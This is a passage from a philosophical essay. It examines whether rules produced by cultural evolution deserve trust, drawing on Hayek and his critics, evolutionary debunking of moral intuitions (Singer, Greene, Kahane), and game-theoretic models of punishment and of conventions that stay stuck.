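Punishment provides a better reply to Vanberg. If villagers fine a water thief more than he gains by stealing, C becomes negative, and selection within the village also favours the rule. Each villager would still prefer to leave the punishing to someone else, but this is a smaller problem, because gossip and exclusion take little effort and people seldom need to punish anyone once nearly everybody complies.

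### Explaining groups through individuals

Critics also accuse Hayek of abandoning methodological individualism, the principle that we should explain social events by what individuals think and do. He had defended this principle for years against theorists who treated societies as organisms. Caldwell lists the charge among the main criticisms of Hayek's evolutionary writings, and Steele finds that these writings curiously converge with the theories Hayek had once attacked.

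The current theory largely avoids this difficulty because it explains the spread of norms by whom individuals copy, punish, marry and join, and a group's success is an average or total of what happens to its members. Steele's criticism applies better to passages where Hayek wrote as though a practice's benefit to the group were enough to explain why people keep it. That benefit alone does not explain why a farmer who would rather take the water would follow the rule.

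### Whether the groups have to compete

Steele agreed with Hayek that useful institutions can develop without anyone planning them, but he thought competition between groups had little to do with it. He compared social practices to the bicycle. Many inventors altered the models they knew and riders kept the changes that worked, so the modern bicycle draws on more knowledge than any one of them had. These improvements did not depend on nations with worse bicycles dying out. Steele thought people had developed property, greetings and punishments for adultery in much the same way, and that Hume had understood this better than Hayek.

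He also argued that group selection is too slow to explain how fast customs change, and that it fits recorded history badly. The English political system developed over centuries within one continuous society, not through selection among thousands of competing societies. Conquest doesn't reliably spread the conquerors' culture. For example, the grandchildren of the Scandinavians who conquered Normandy spoke only Norman French.

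Steele used an analogy with parasites to show that Hayek's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Groups with harmless lice are more likely to survive than groups with deadly ones, but we don't infer that the lice we inherited are good for us. Lice pass quickly from person to person, so their success depends little on whether the group survives. A fashion or a religion can spread in the same way, and might even if it slightly harmed every group that adopted it.

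The theory's defenders can answer the objection about speed by pointing to imitation and migration, which work much faster than extinction. But Steele thought that imitation undermined Hayek's case for distrusting reason. A villager who wants to copy a richer village has to decide which of its customs made it rich, and he could easily copy its festivals instead of its contracts. If he chooses well, his judgement has helped to select the rule. A tradition formed this way deserves respect mainly as a record of what many people found useful, which is close to Mill's view.

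The bicycle is a good model for things people can soon tell are working, as a rider can within minutes. People can't tell so quickly whether a way of preparing manioc works or whether a rule of inheritance will be good for their great-grandchildren. We most need selection without understanding to explain such cases, but it is very slow if it depends on whole groups failing. So we have the least reason to expect good rules where the benefits take several generations to appear and conditions have changed in the meantime.

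Rules may also improve without much selection of any kind. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that customs may appear well designed mainly because people transmit them in biased ways. For instance, if each generation remembers the version of a debt rule that seems fairest, the rule could become fairer even if no village failed and nobody copied a richer neighbour.

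### Whether kinship and reciprocity are enough

Some evolutionary psychologists think we can explain human cooperation without cultural group selection. Animals help relatives because relatives share their genes. Zywicki gives the example of a ground squirrel that risks her life by calling to warn her siblings of a predator. Animals that meet repeatedly can also gain by returning favours. On this view, people evolved these tendencies in small Stone Age groups, where nearly everyone was a relative or a long-term acquaintance, and still behave the same way in cities full of strangers.

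Supporters of cultural group selection accept that kinship and reciprocity matter, but doubt that they are enough to explain human cooperation. They point out that nearly every society has formal rules about marriage and the duties of relatives, and that third parties enforce them. If instinct were enough to make families cooperate, people would have little need for such rules. Stone Age instincts also don't easily explain why societies differ so much in how well strangers cooperate, since people everywhere inherited much the same instincts.

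This is an argument for the importance of norms, which could have spread by Steele's process of trial and error. Barclay and Krupp (2016), in *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, conclude that the theory's supporters have shown that cultural group selection is plausible, but not that it came first as a cause. In their reply to critics, *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism* (2016), the supporters report that most commentators gave the process some role in human evolution, although some were much more sceptical. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much it explains. Someone who wants to use the theory to defend a particular rule would have to show that the rule spread in this way, which is much harder than showing that some rules did.

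### Why surviving rules need not be the best

In 1998 the economist Glen Whitman defended Hayek against the common accusation that he believed whatever survives must be the best. Whitman argued that Hayek's theory does not imply that evolution produces the best possible rules. This seems right, because selection can only act on rules that some group has tried. If five villages have five different rules about water, the most successful of them may still be worse than a sixth that nobody thought of. Hayek's own remarks about survival and coercion show that he did not believe evolution produces the best possible rules.

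But this defence weakens Hayek's argument against reformers. If existing rules may be far from the best, a reformer with good evidence can reasonably hope to improve them. Hayek accepted this and recommended that judges and legislators change one rule at a time, testing each change against the rest of the system. Steele objected that this advice conflicts with the theory. Hayek thought selection acts on a group's rules as a whole, so a judge who changes one rule creates a system that no group has ever tried. Selection also gives us no reason to think a consistent set of rules works better than an inconsistent one.

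Hayek could reply that a small change leaves most of a successful system in place and is easier to reverse if it goes wrong. This is sensible advice, but it applies to any complicated system that nobody fully understands, however the system arose. A small change can also do harm, as when the manioc cook leaves out the two days of waiting.

How much trust a rule deserves may also depend on its age. Overcoming Bias' *More Fatal Conceits* argues that over the last few centuries cultures have become less varied, selection among them has weakened, and customs and conditions have both changed faster. If this is correct, selection provides some evidence about the rule that people should keep their contracts, which many societies have followed through famines, wars and changes of government, but almost none about a custom the whole world adopted within the last fifty years.

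## The evolutionary case against trusting commonsense morality

Hayek thought rules that had survived centuries of competition deserved some respect. Other writers have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. They focus less on rules than on moral intuitions, the immediate judgements people make without conscious reasoning. Ross relied on an intuition when he judged that Ted should keep his promise to help with the harvest. Critics of utilitarianism usually rely on intuitions too, describing a case where the theory gives an answer most people find wrong.

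The argument against relying on these intuitions runs as follows:

1. Evolution explains why people have many of their moral intuitions.
2. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors to leave descendants, whether or not it gave them true moral beliefs.
3. If the cause of an intuition had nothing to do with its truth, having the intuition is no evidence that it is true.
4. So these intuitions give no support to the rules that people defend by appealing to them.

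If the evolutionary argument succeeds, it leaves us with no reason to believe the rules, though they could still be correct. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, compares this to the situation of people who learn that they admire their cult leader only because someone brainwashed them. The leader might still be a great man, but they no longer have any reason to think so.

### Singer on kinship, favours and runaway trolleys

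Hume observed that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews and his nephews more than his cousins, and that people's sense of duty follows the same order. He could not say why affection follows this order. Peter Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) answers that natural selection favours love of relatives roughly in proportion to the genes shared with them. By descent, a man shares about half his genes with a child, a quarter with a nephew and an eighth with a cousin.

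Singer explained fairness by the exchange of favours. A monkey that picks parasites off another expects the same in return, and may attack a partner who doesn't reciprocate. Such exchanges are advantageous as long as the help benefits the receiver more than it burdens the giver, and cheats don't gain by cheating. Animals that could talk might call returning a favour "right" and cheating "wrong". Singer therefore thought Hume was only partly correct to call justice a human invention, because people invented the detailed rules but their anger at cheats is much older.

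Singer's aim was to cast doubt on the intuitions that philosophers use as evidence, not to justify favouring relatives or punishing cheats. He pointed out that "more evolved" does not mean "better". He cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people said at once that this was wrong. When reminded that the story ruled out each harm they mentioned, many replied that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was.

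This shows that people's stated reasons are often not what moved them, but it doesn't show that the intuition is foolish. A Tukanoan woman could not have explained why she left her manioc for two more days either. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's view that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. Things turn out well in the story, but people who condemn the siblings may be responding to a real risk that they cannot put into words.

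Singer's main example was a pair of cases about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people say you should throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person, but should not push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path, even if that is the only way to stop it. Some philosophers have tried to justify this difference on the ground that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. But most people also approve of switching the trolley onto a loop where a large man is lying, so that his body stops it before it reaches the five, even though this uses him as a means too.

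Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, looked for the cause of these judgments instead of a justification for them. He and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the case involved harming someone at close quarters. The minority who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people could attack one another only by hitting, pushing, strangling or clubbing, so they developed strong feelings about doing these things but not about killing someone by throwing a switch. Singer concluded that the difference between the cases has no moral importance, and that you should save the five in both.

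### Whether the science does any work

In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker objected that the neuroscience adds nothing to this argument. Even if brain scans show that people are reacting to physical closeness, we can infer that they are mistaken only if closeness makes no moral difference, which no scan can show. Singer had to supply this premise himself, by asking what the moral importance of the difference was and answering "none". Berker argued that if we accept this answer, we can reject the intuition without any neuroscience.

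Berker is right about the premise, and Singer himself had said that Greene's data could not prove any moral view without further argument. But the experiments can still reveal what influences our moral intuitions. An examiner may know that he shouldn't be marking neatness, yet need a study to discover that he gives higher marks to neat handwriting. Moral intuitions are similar, since most people cannot say why they distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case.

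Even the experimental findings were disputed for a time. Berker criticised the analysis of response times in Greene's first study. Greene's group published another study in 2008, partly to address this problem, and still found the pattern they had predicted.

### Benevolence and the bees

If evolution discredits moral intuitions, it seems to threaten utilitarianism as well, because utilitarianism also rests on intuitions. Singer thought these were different in kind. He doubted that evolution produced the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, because selection gave people no general love of humanity. He called this judgement a rational intuition and compared it to Sidgwick's axioms.

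In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) developed this idea to solve a problem Sidgwick left open. Sidgwick found rational egoism and universal benevolence equally reasonable. Rational egoism is the principle that each person should pursue only his own good. Universal benevolence is the principle that one individual's good is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. The two often conflict, and Sidgwick could not show that reason requires us to choose benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families, but cannot explain the belief that they should make sacrifices for strangers. They concluded that we should trust benevolence and doubt both egoism and partiality.

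They found support in Sidgwick's reply to Darwin, who had suggested that if people lived as hive-bees do, a mother would think it her duty to kill her fertile daughters. Crisp (2025) recounts the reply in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a reassessment that shares the earlier paper's title. Sidgwick answered that the example may cast doubt on particular commonsense duties, such as a mother's duty to protect her daughter, but not on the abstract principle that one individual's good counts for as much as another's. A thoughtful bee could come to distrust her feelings about daughters and still see that this principle is true.

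This answer needs an account of how natural selection could produce creatures that recognise such a principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that selection favoured a general ability to reason because it helps with finding food and avoiding danger. People can also use that ability to grasp truths that never helped anyone to survive, much as they can use it to do advanced mathematics. If benevolence is such a truth, thoughtful people in different places should arrive at it, and De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite teachings from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence that they have. Crisp doubts that this is much evidence, because most of these teachings rest on social roles or on returning benefits and are far from strict impartiality. An egoist could also find approval of a reasonable self-love in the same traditions.

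De Lazari-Radek and Singer do not deny that parents should do more for their own children. As Crisp quotes them, they hold that this duty needs a better justification than our strong feeling that it is right. Sidgwick had already offered one when he argued that people usually do the most good by looking after the few they know well.

### How good the evolutionary explanations are

Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, doubts that evolution explains egoism or commonsense partiality very well. He imagines Jack, a man too old to have more children, who can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. If his mother would benefit much more than either of the others, and nothing else favours them, most people think he should help her. But selection should have favoured the belief that he should help his daughter, who can still pass on his genes. It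 should also have worked against pure egoism, since parents unwilling to make sacrifices for their children would tend to leave fewer descendants than willing ones.

A debunker could answer that selection produces rough feelings, not exact rules. Jack's mother looked after him for years, so the habit of returning favours might explain why he feels he should help her. That may be right, but if kinship can explain helping a daughter and reciprocity can explain helping a mother instead, it is hard to imagine a family duty that the theory could not explain.

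Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, similarly complains that the whole field offers "how-possibly" explanations, which describe how a belief might have arisen without showing that it did arise that way. His main example is the incest taboo. According to a popular theory, people evolved an aversion to sex with those they grew up with, and this aversion became the taboo. But the taboo concerns siblings, not childhood companions, and it applies to everybody, whereas the aversion affects only a person's own conduct. Someone can dislike eating snails without thinking that others should be forbidden to eat them. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* likewise questions whether natural selection produced human morality in the way that leading debunkers suppose.

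Cofnas uses this point against de Lazari-Radek and Singer. If a merely possible explanation is not enough to discredit a belief, then partiality has not been discredited. If it is enough, then benevolence is open to doubt too, because someone can think up a possible explanation for it. Hooker, for example, suggests that the utilitarian intuition may have spread with the idea of a perfectly impartial and benevolent god.

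### The badness of pain

Kahane grants the evolutionary claims for the sake of argument and finds a deeper difficulty. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. To get any guidance from it, we have to add something, such as the belief that suffering is bad, and that belief is the easiest to explain by evolution. Kahane quotes the philosopher Sharon Street's example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would presumably leave few descendants.

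So de Lazari-Radek and Singer face a dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the belief that parents owe more to their own children, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, and benevolence then requires us to share out equally something we cannot identify. If the belief about pain survives its evolutionary explanation, the belief about children may too.

Kahane considers several ways to avoid this problem. One could deny that evolution explains our belief about pain, but this would also undermine the evolutionary explanation of egoism. A tendency to look after oneself aids survival only if it comes with some idea of what is harmful, so selection must have favoured the two together. One could instead claim that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but many people say that reason also confirms their special duties to their families.

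A more elaborate defence starts by assuming that pain really is bad. Pain usually accompanies injury, so selection made animals avoid it, and people who are disposed to avoid pain come to believe that it is bad. On that assumption their belief is true, although selection favoured it because it was useful, not because it was true. This seems circular, but its defenders answer that we also can't show our eyesight to be reliable without trusting some of what we see. Kahane leaves this dispute open and points out only that a devoted parent may use the same method, starting from the assumption that her child really does have a special claim on her.

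Street avoids this problem by rejecting moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels. She argues that realists have two options. They can say that selection pushed our beliefs in directions unrelated to the moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if many of those beliefs were correct. Or they can say that selection favoured true moral beliefs, but then they have to explain how the truth of those beliefs helped anyone survive. Street thinks we do know some things about value, so she concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. On this view, evolution produced those attitudes, and there is no independent moral truth that they could fail to match. The view also implies that pain is bad because we are so strongly set against it. But most people are also strongly set on favouring their children, and Kahane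 thinks a strictly impartial morality would be very hard to defend if value depends on such attitudes.

A utilitarian might argue that pain is a special case because someone with toothache is directly aware of how bad it is and doesn't need an intuition to tell them. Kahane replies that being aware of what pain feels like is not the same as being aware that it is objectively bad. This reply may not persuade everyone, but it leaves the utilitarian relying on something other than evolution, as Kahane advises.

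### Crisp's second thoughts

Crisp, who introduced an online discussion of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's paper when it appeared, still thought in December 2025 that egoism can resist debunking at least as well as benevolence can. Evolution favours concern for oneself and one's relatives, so it explains neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. Even if a bias towards oneself helped people survive, that need not discredit egoism, any more than the usefulness of arithmetic discredits the belief that 7 + 5 = 12.

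Crisp has nevertheless moved towards their conclusion. He now finds it undeniable that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce the greatest happiness. Someone may object that this could require injustice. Crisp responds by comparing two acts that involve exactly the same injustice, one of which produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person would be indifferent between them. He is less sure that we have a reason to give special weight to our own good. He would doubt the rationality of beings who threw away happiness for no reason more than that of beings who gave their own good no special weight. Egoism also depends on there being a self that lasts through time, and he has become more sympathetic to the Buddhist view that there is none.

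Crisp's principle is much weaker than utilitarianism. Ross could accept it, because he also thought we have a duty to do good. In the harvest case other things are not equal, since Ted has made a promise to Ed and none to Belinda. Crisp's argument therefore supports the view that consequences matter, but it does not show that nothing else does. Crisp also thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally able colleagues should suspend judgement, and he proposes pausing the debate between moral theories to study where morality and moral disagreement come from.

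### Greene on familiar and unfamiliar problems

In his version of the argument, Greene (2015, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*) judges an intuition by whether the process that produced it had a chance to adapt it to the problem at hand. He does not reject an intuition merely because it evolved. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional responses, which work well in the conditions that shaped them. The manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slower and leaves more room for error but can deal with new conditions.

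Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, quotes Greene's account of how the automatic settings acquire their information. It can come from the trial and error of our biological ancestors, as with fear of snakes, from other people's experience, as when someone who has never been shot fears guns, or from our own, as when a child touches a hot stove. Greene thinks it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our instincts to be reliable on unfamiliar problems, which none of these sources has prepared us for, so we should rely more on reasoning to solve them. He suspects that climate change, global poverty and the footbridge case are all unfamiliar problems. He also thinks that conscious reasoning tends to produce judgements based on consequences, while quick emotion tends to produce judgements based on duties and rights. His principle therefore favours judgements based on consequences when a problem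 is unfamiliar.

Dale objects that nobody can say which problems are unfamiliar. Greene's example of an unfamiliar problem is driving a car for the first time, but a new driver can already judge distances and coordinate hand and eye, and has probably spent years as a passenger. Even an old problem such as disease involves new patients, treatments and costs. Every decision is familiar in some respects and new in others, so Dale concludes that we should abandon the distinction.

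That seems too drastic, because a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary. It would be more helpful to ask what an intuition was learned from, as Greene's later paper does. He says good intuitions require good data (a representative range of cases) and good training (feedback that rewards what we actually value). He illustrates the need for good training with a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison it cannot taste. The rat has plenty of experience with the food, but the taste of each meal rewards it for eating more.

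In the same paper, Greene says he once thought an innate response to personal violence might explain people's reluctance to push the stranger off the footbridge, but now thinks learning within a person's lifetime plays the larger part. This undercuts Singer's story about ancestors with clubs, though Greene doesn't think it does much to vindicate the intuition. A person who has always found that shoving people hurts them will recoil from shoving the stranger, even in an invented case where his death would save five others.

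Greene concludes that intuitions handle everyday conflicts between a person's interests and those of his group well. Most people feel that lying, stealing and breaking promises are wrong in such cases, and generations of living together have trained these feelings well. Intuitions do much worse when groups disagree, because each group has trained its members to feel that its own ways are right.

This division is useful, but it slightly overrates how well moral instincts work within a group. People have been marrying for thousands of years, so a husband who felt that his wife owed him obedience was facing a familiar problem. His feelings had been rewarded many times, but by an arrangement that suited husbands. Greene's condition about training covers this case if we ask whose interests the feedback served. Answering that question requires some view of what is valuable, because we can't tell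 whether an instinct has worked well without knowing what it was supposed to achieve. So Greene has not entirely escaped Berker's objection, although he says that his principle presupposes nothing about what is morally good.

### Norms as a map of what sustains cooperation

The second premise of the debunking argument is that selection favoured moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and moral realism*, deny that this was always so. They propose that moral facts are facts about cooperation and about the conditions and practices that support or undermine it. If so, people who got these facts right would have cooperated more successfully, and selection would have had some tendency to favour true moral beliefs. They compare such beliefs to a map that helps people find their way through many kinds of social situation.

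For example, villagers might believe that it is wrong to keep a borrowed plough past the agreed day. If neighbours stop lending when people return things late, the belief reflects a real danger to the practice of lending. A family that holds it can borrow again next spring, even if its members have never thought about why punctuality matters. This answers Street by explaining how the truth of a moral belief could help someone survive.

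Sterelny and Fraser say their vindication is "at most partial". Selection for true beliefs is only one part of the complicated history of human moral thinking. They place moral concepts on a scale from those that science has vindicated to those, like witchcraft, that it has shown to refer to nothing, and think many everyday concepts fall in the middle.

Critics can accept all the facts about ploughs and still deny that they are moral facts. Late returns put an end to lending, so we should return ploughs on time if we want lending to continue, but it does not follow that we ought to want this. People who say that murder is wrong do not usually mean that it is wrong only for those who value cooperation. An intelligent but solitary species might gain nothing from cooperating, yet it would be odd to conclude that its members may torture one another. Millum (2008), in *A Biological Alternative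 to Moral Explanations*, had already described a biological function of morality that could explain what some realists use moral facts to explain, but still argued against the realists. Cofnas holds more generally that natural causes explain our moral beliefs well enough without any moral facts.

Cooperation can also be bad for other people. The slave-owners Mill described were cooperating when they protected one another's property in slaves, and a norm against sheltering runaways helped sustain their cooperation. If moral facts were simply facts about what sustains cooperation, that norm would have tracked a moral fact. Sterelny and Fraser could reply that the slaves must be counted too, and that an arrangement maintained by violence is not cooperation. But then a standard of fairness or welfare separates good cooperation from bad, and we would need some other reason to think that selection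 favoured beliefs that meet this standard.

### Moral truth and welfare

Much of this debate concerns whether intuitions reveal moral truths. Even if they don't, commonsense rules could still do more good than harm. Disgust at rotting meat evolved because people who felt it were less likely to die of food poisoning, and a cook is wise to heed it whether or not it reveals any objective foulness in the meat. Similarly, people's horror of promise-breaking might lead them to act in ways that make others better off, even if it reveals no moral truth.

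The debunking argument therefore mainly undermines the authority of the rules. If it is sound, Ross cannot use our conviction about Ted as evidence that a promise matters apart from its effects. But we can investigate whether promise-keeping helps farmers by studying their harvests, without knowing where the conviction came from. Similarly, in Darwin's bee example, a mother's feeling that she must kill her fertile daughters would be no evidence that she had a duty to do so, but acting on it might still spare the other bees a great deal of suffering if rival queens would otherwise tear the hive apart.

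The debunkers themselves use this distinction. Hooker explains that de Lazari-Radek and Singer want people to keep teaching the familiar rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking, and to use them when making decisions. Singer would push the stranger to save the five, but he adds that we may not want to praise anyone who is capable of it, in case they do it again when it saves nobody. A heuristic, or mental shortcut, can be worth using even though it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Singer (2005), *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, argues that understanding the part heuristics play in moral judgement weakens the objection that utilitarianism clashes with our intuitions.

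Hooker thinks de Lazari-Radek and Singer concede more than they realise. They accept that blaming someone for following the best decision procedure could hardly do any good. Most people also believe that calling an act wrong implies that the person who did it normally deserves blame. If that is right, Hooker argues, the rules that determine when people deserve blame also determine which acts are wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer instead hold that breaking a useful rule in secret can be right, even though the public should condemn it if it is discovered. Their position is consistent, but it separates wrongness from blame more sharply than most people would.

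The evolutionary critics do remove one argument for the tendency claim, Hare's idea that moral intuitions evolved to maximise utility. If intuitions evolved because they helped people leave descendants, we cannot assume that they maximise utility. A jealous man who never lets his wife out of his sight may have more children of his own than a trusting man, but make himself and his wife miserable. The tendency claim also relies on at least one conviction that evolution can easily explain, that suffering is bad. Anyone who dismisses all convictions of this kind cannot say whether a rule does good or harm.

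Partiality towards one's own children can be a good guide in one situation and a poor one in another. The strength of the feeling does not prove that parents have a special duty. But a mother is already in the house when her baby cries at night and knows what the crying means, so a rule that makes parents responsible for their own children probably does a great deal of good. Being close by gives her no such advantage when she is choosing between buying her child a tenth toy and paying for a stranger's child to see a doctor, yet she still feels inclined to buy the toy.

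## Whether selection favours good rules or only stable ones

The debunking argument concerns whether natural selection gave people true moral beliefs. Sugden, the economist who took up Hume's account of property, raised a similar doubt about Hayek's appeal to cultural selection. In *The Evolution of the Market*, he agreed with Hayek that markets and morals evolved without a designer. But evolution selects whatever replicates well, and Sugden saw no reason to approve of a rule, or to avoid interfering with it, just because it had spread.

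### Rules that spread like viruses

Hayek had argued that market rules can feed more people, so groups that adopt them grow and absorb other groups. Sugden doubted that growth leads groups to absorb others. The larger population doesn't always win a war, and market societies may be no better than others at fighting, because armies depend on command rather than exchange. A country with a badly planned economy can still have an efficient army. The effects of peaceful growth are just as hard to predict. If farmers enclose the land where their neighbours hunt, the hunters will dwindle. But if the neighbours depend on hiring farmers as labourers, growth in the farming population will lower wages, and the neighbours will multiply too.

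Sugden suggested explaining the survival of rules, not of groups. A rule lasts if each person chooses to follow it when most others do, and it spreads easily if people benefit from following it even when few others do. Suppose people who farm and fish for their own use meet traders. The first few who sell their fish do better than their neighbours, who copy them, and the self-sufficient way of life breaks down. Trade will spread because each person gained by taking it up, even if they then fish until there are no fish left. Sugden compared such rules to deadly viruses, many of which spread very successfully among people.

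The comparison is a little too pessimistic. A virus infects people whether or not it does them any good, but the fishermen took up trade because it made the first traders better off. A rule that spreads in this way has to benefit the people who adopt it, or at least seem to. It can still harm their children, or people who had no part in the choice. Hayek had written that the constraints of the market selected us by enabling us to survive, and Sugden replied that perhaps "these constraints selected us because we enabled them to survive". Sugden thought markets probably do increase population, and objected only to inferring this from the fact that they evolved.

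### How punishment can hold any rule in place

People also follow rules that bring them no benefit, because their neighbours will punish them if they don't. Suppose a village expects every household to give an annual feast. Hosting lowers a household's welfare by 2 units and attending the other feasts raises it by 1, so the custom leaves everyone 1 unit worse off than if nobody gave feasts. A household that refuses to host still gains 1 from attending, but it loses 5 because its neighbours won't help with its harvest, which leaves it 4 units worse off. No household gains by refusing on its own, even if all of them would be glad to see the custom end.

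The custom's effect on the village makes no difference to this calculation. A punishment of 5 outweighs a cost of 2 whether the custom lowers everyone's welfare by 1 or raises it by 10, because a household that refuses still shares in the effects of the other households' compliance. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the modern theory of cultural evolution, published a model with this result in their 1992 paper "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups".

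The custom depends on how many neighbours are ready to punish. If each neighbour accounts for an equal share of the loss of 5, households will give feasts as long as more than 40 per cent of their neighbours would punish a refusal, since 40 per cent of 5 is 2. If fewer would, the feasts will stop. The village therefore has two equilibria, one with feasts and one without, and may end up in either by accident.

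People who punish others also lose something by it, so we need to explain why anyone does it. Suppose each household has 100 neighbours, and a household that shuns an offender takes 0.05 from it and loses 0.01 itself. If half the neighbours refused to give feasts, a household that shunned them all would lose 0.5 a year. Once everyone accepts the custom, the only offenders are those who forget or fall ill. If each household has a one in a thousand chance of this in any year, a household willing to punish will have an average of 0.1 offenders a year to shun, and will lose only 0.001 a year by doing so.

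The burden of shunning others is tiny, but a household that gives its feast and never shuns anyone still does slightly better than its neighbours. If people copy whoever is most successful, they will gradually stop shunning, and then stop giving feasts. Villagers could punish those who fail to shun, but someone would then have to punish those who neglected this duty, and so on without end.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, solved this problem by assuming that people copy the majority as well as the successful. Let *a* be the weight they give to copying the majority, from 0 to 1. Without any punishment, *a* would have to be more than 0.5 to sustain a costly practice. Henrich and Boyd thought this extremely unlikely, because in such a society no new practice could ever spread. But to sustain punishment once nearly everyone complies, *a* has to be only about

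(chance of a mistake) × (cost of punishing) / (loss inflicted).

In the village this is 0.001 × 0.01/0.05, or 0.0002. Villagers who copied the majority only very slightly would go on punishing.

If the disadvantage of punishing is still too large, more levels of punishment will help. Villagers need to punish a failure to punish only when one household forgets its feast and another then forgets to shun it. With these numbers, the disadvantage falls by a factor of ten at each level, so at some level the tendency to copy the majority will outweigh it, however weak that tendency is. People who punish at that level make it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down, until it is worthwhile to hold the feast.

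Henrich and Boyd wanted to explain cooperation, so the practice in their model benefits the group. But everyone shares this benefit equally, so it cancels out when they compare people who comply with people who don't. Their explanation therefore works just as well for the feasts. They also point out that a group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is stable too, and that their model of a single group gives no reason to expect the better outcome.

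Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can produce a great deal of cooperation without competition between groups. If they are right, the theory of punishment would be simpler, but people could still use punishment to enforce a harmful rule.

A more promising objection is that people punish some kinds of behaviour more readily than others. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* examines whether people in economic games punish players who take advantage of others' cooperation, however common this is, or players who depart from what most others do. The evidence favours the first explanation, so a rule that requires people to contribute to a common good should be easier to enforce than an arbitrary one.

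But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the feasts look like contributions to a common good. A household that attends every feast and never gives one seems to be taking advantage of its neighbours, and they may resent that without asking whether the feasts are worth holding. People also sometimes punish those who do contribute. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* reports that this is more common in countries with lower GDP. Most models of punishment exclude such behaviour from the start. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every possible strategy and found that coordinated punishment of cooperators could undermine cooperation under some conditions.

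### Staying with the worse of two conventions

A population can remain stuck with a poor rule even if nobody punishes anyone. Suppose shepherds have always guarded their own flocks at night. They would do better under a new rule that two neighbours put their sheep in one fold and take turns to watch. Each gets 10 if both follow the new rule and 7 if both follow the old one. A shepherd who relies on the new rule while his neighbour follows the old one loses his sheep and gets 0. The neighbour gets 6, because the unguarded sheep attract wolves.

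| Your rule | Your neighbour follows the new rule | Your neighbour follows the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | 0 |
| Old | 6 | 7 |

Let p be the proportion of other shepherds who follow the new rule. A shepherd who follows it can expect 10p, and one who follows the old rule can expect 6p + 7(1 − p), or 7 − p. The new rule gives the higher expected return only if 10p is greater than 7 − p, so p must be greater than 7/11, or about 64 per cent.

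If 60 per cent of the shepherds have switched to the new rule, they average 6 and the others average 6.4. Some who switched will go back to the old rule, which makes the new one still less attractive, until nobody follows it. Everyone is also worse off during the change than before it, since both averages are below 7. People who judged the reform by its early results would conclude that it had failed, although it would have made everyone better off if a few more had joined.

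This example counts against the best-rules claim but not the tendency claim, because the old rule is still much better than leaving the sheep unguarded. It also shows that deliberate reform can achieve changes that gradual selection can't. If the shepherds agreed to change on the same night, none would have a reason to go back, since anyone who did would get 6 instead of 10.

So far we have assumed that nobody makes mistakes or tries something new. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) modelled what happens when people keep doing both. People in their model tend to move towards whichever rule is currently more successful, but in any period some also switch at random. Occasionally enough people switch at the same time to move the population from one rule to the other, so we can work out which rule it will follow most of the time. The economist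 H. Peyton Young published a similar model in the same year.

Suppose that ten shepherds in a hamlet all deal with one another equally. Each year, each has a 10 per cent chance of trying the other rule, and then they all adopt whichever rule did better that year. The hamlet leaves the old rule only if at least seven shepherds try the common fold in the same year, because with six, those using the fold would average 5.6 and the others 6.3. It returns to the old rule if at least four abandon the new one. In a given year, the chance that at least four of the ten switch is about 1 in 78, while the chance that at least seven switch is about 1 in 110,000. Over a very long time, the hamlet will therefore follow the old rule, which is the worse one, in more than 99 per cent of years.

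Mailath and colleagues found that the risk-dominant rule prevails in large populations. In a case like this, it is the rule that yields more on average if others are equally likely to follow either. If half the shepherds use the fold, using it yields 5 on average and guarding one's own flock yields 6.5, so the old rule is risk-dominant. It prevails because it is safer, although the new rule is better for everyone. When the two rules have equally bad worst outcomes, the better rule prevails. For example, if a shepherd guarding his own flock also got 0 whenever his neighbour tried the fold, the new rule would yield more once over 7/17 (about 41 per cent) of the others followed it, and it would prevail in the long run.

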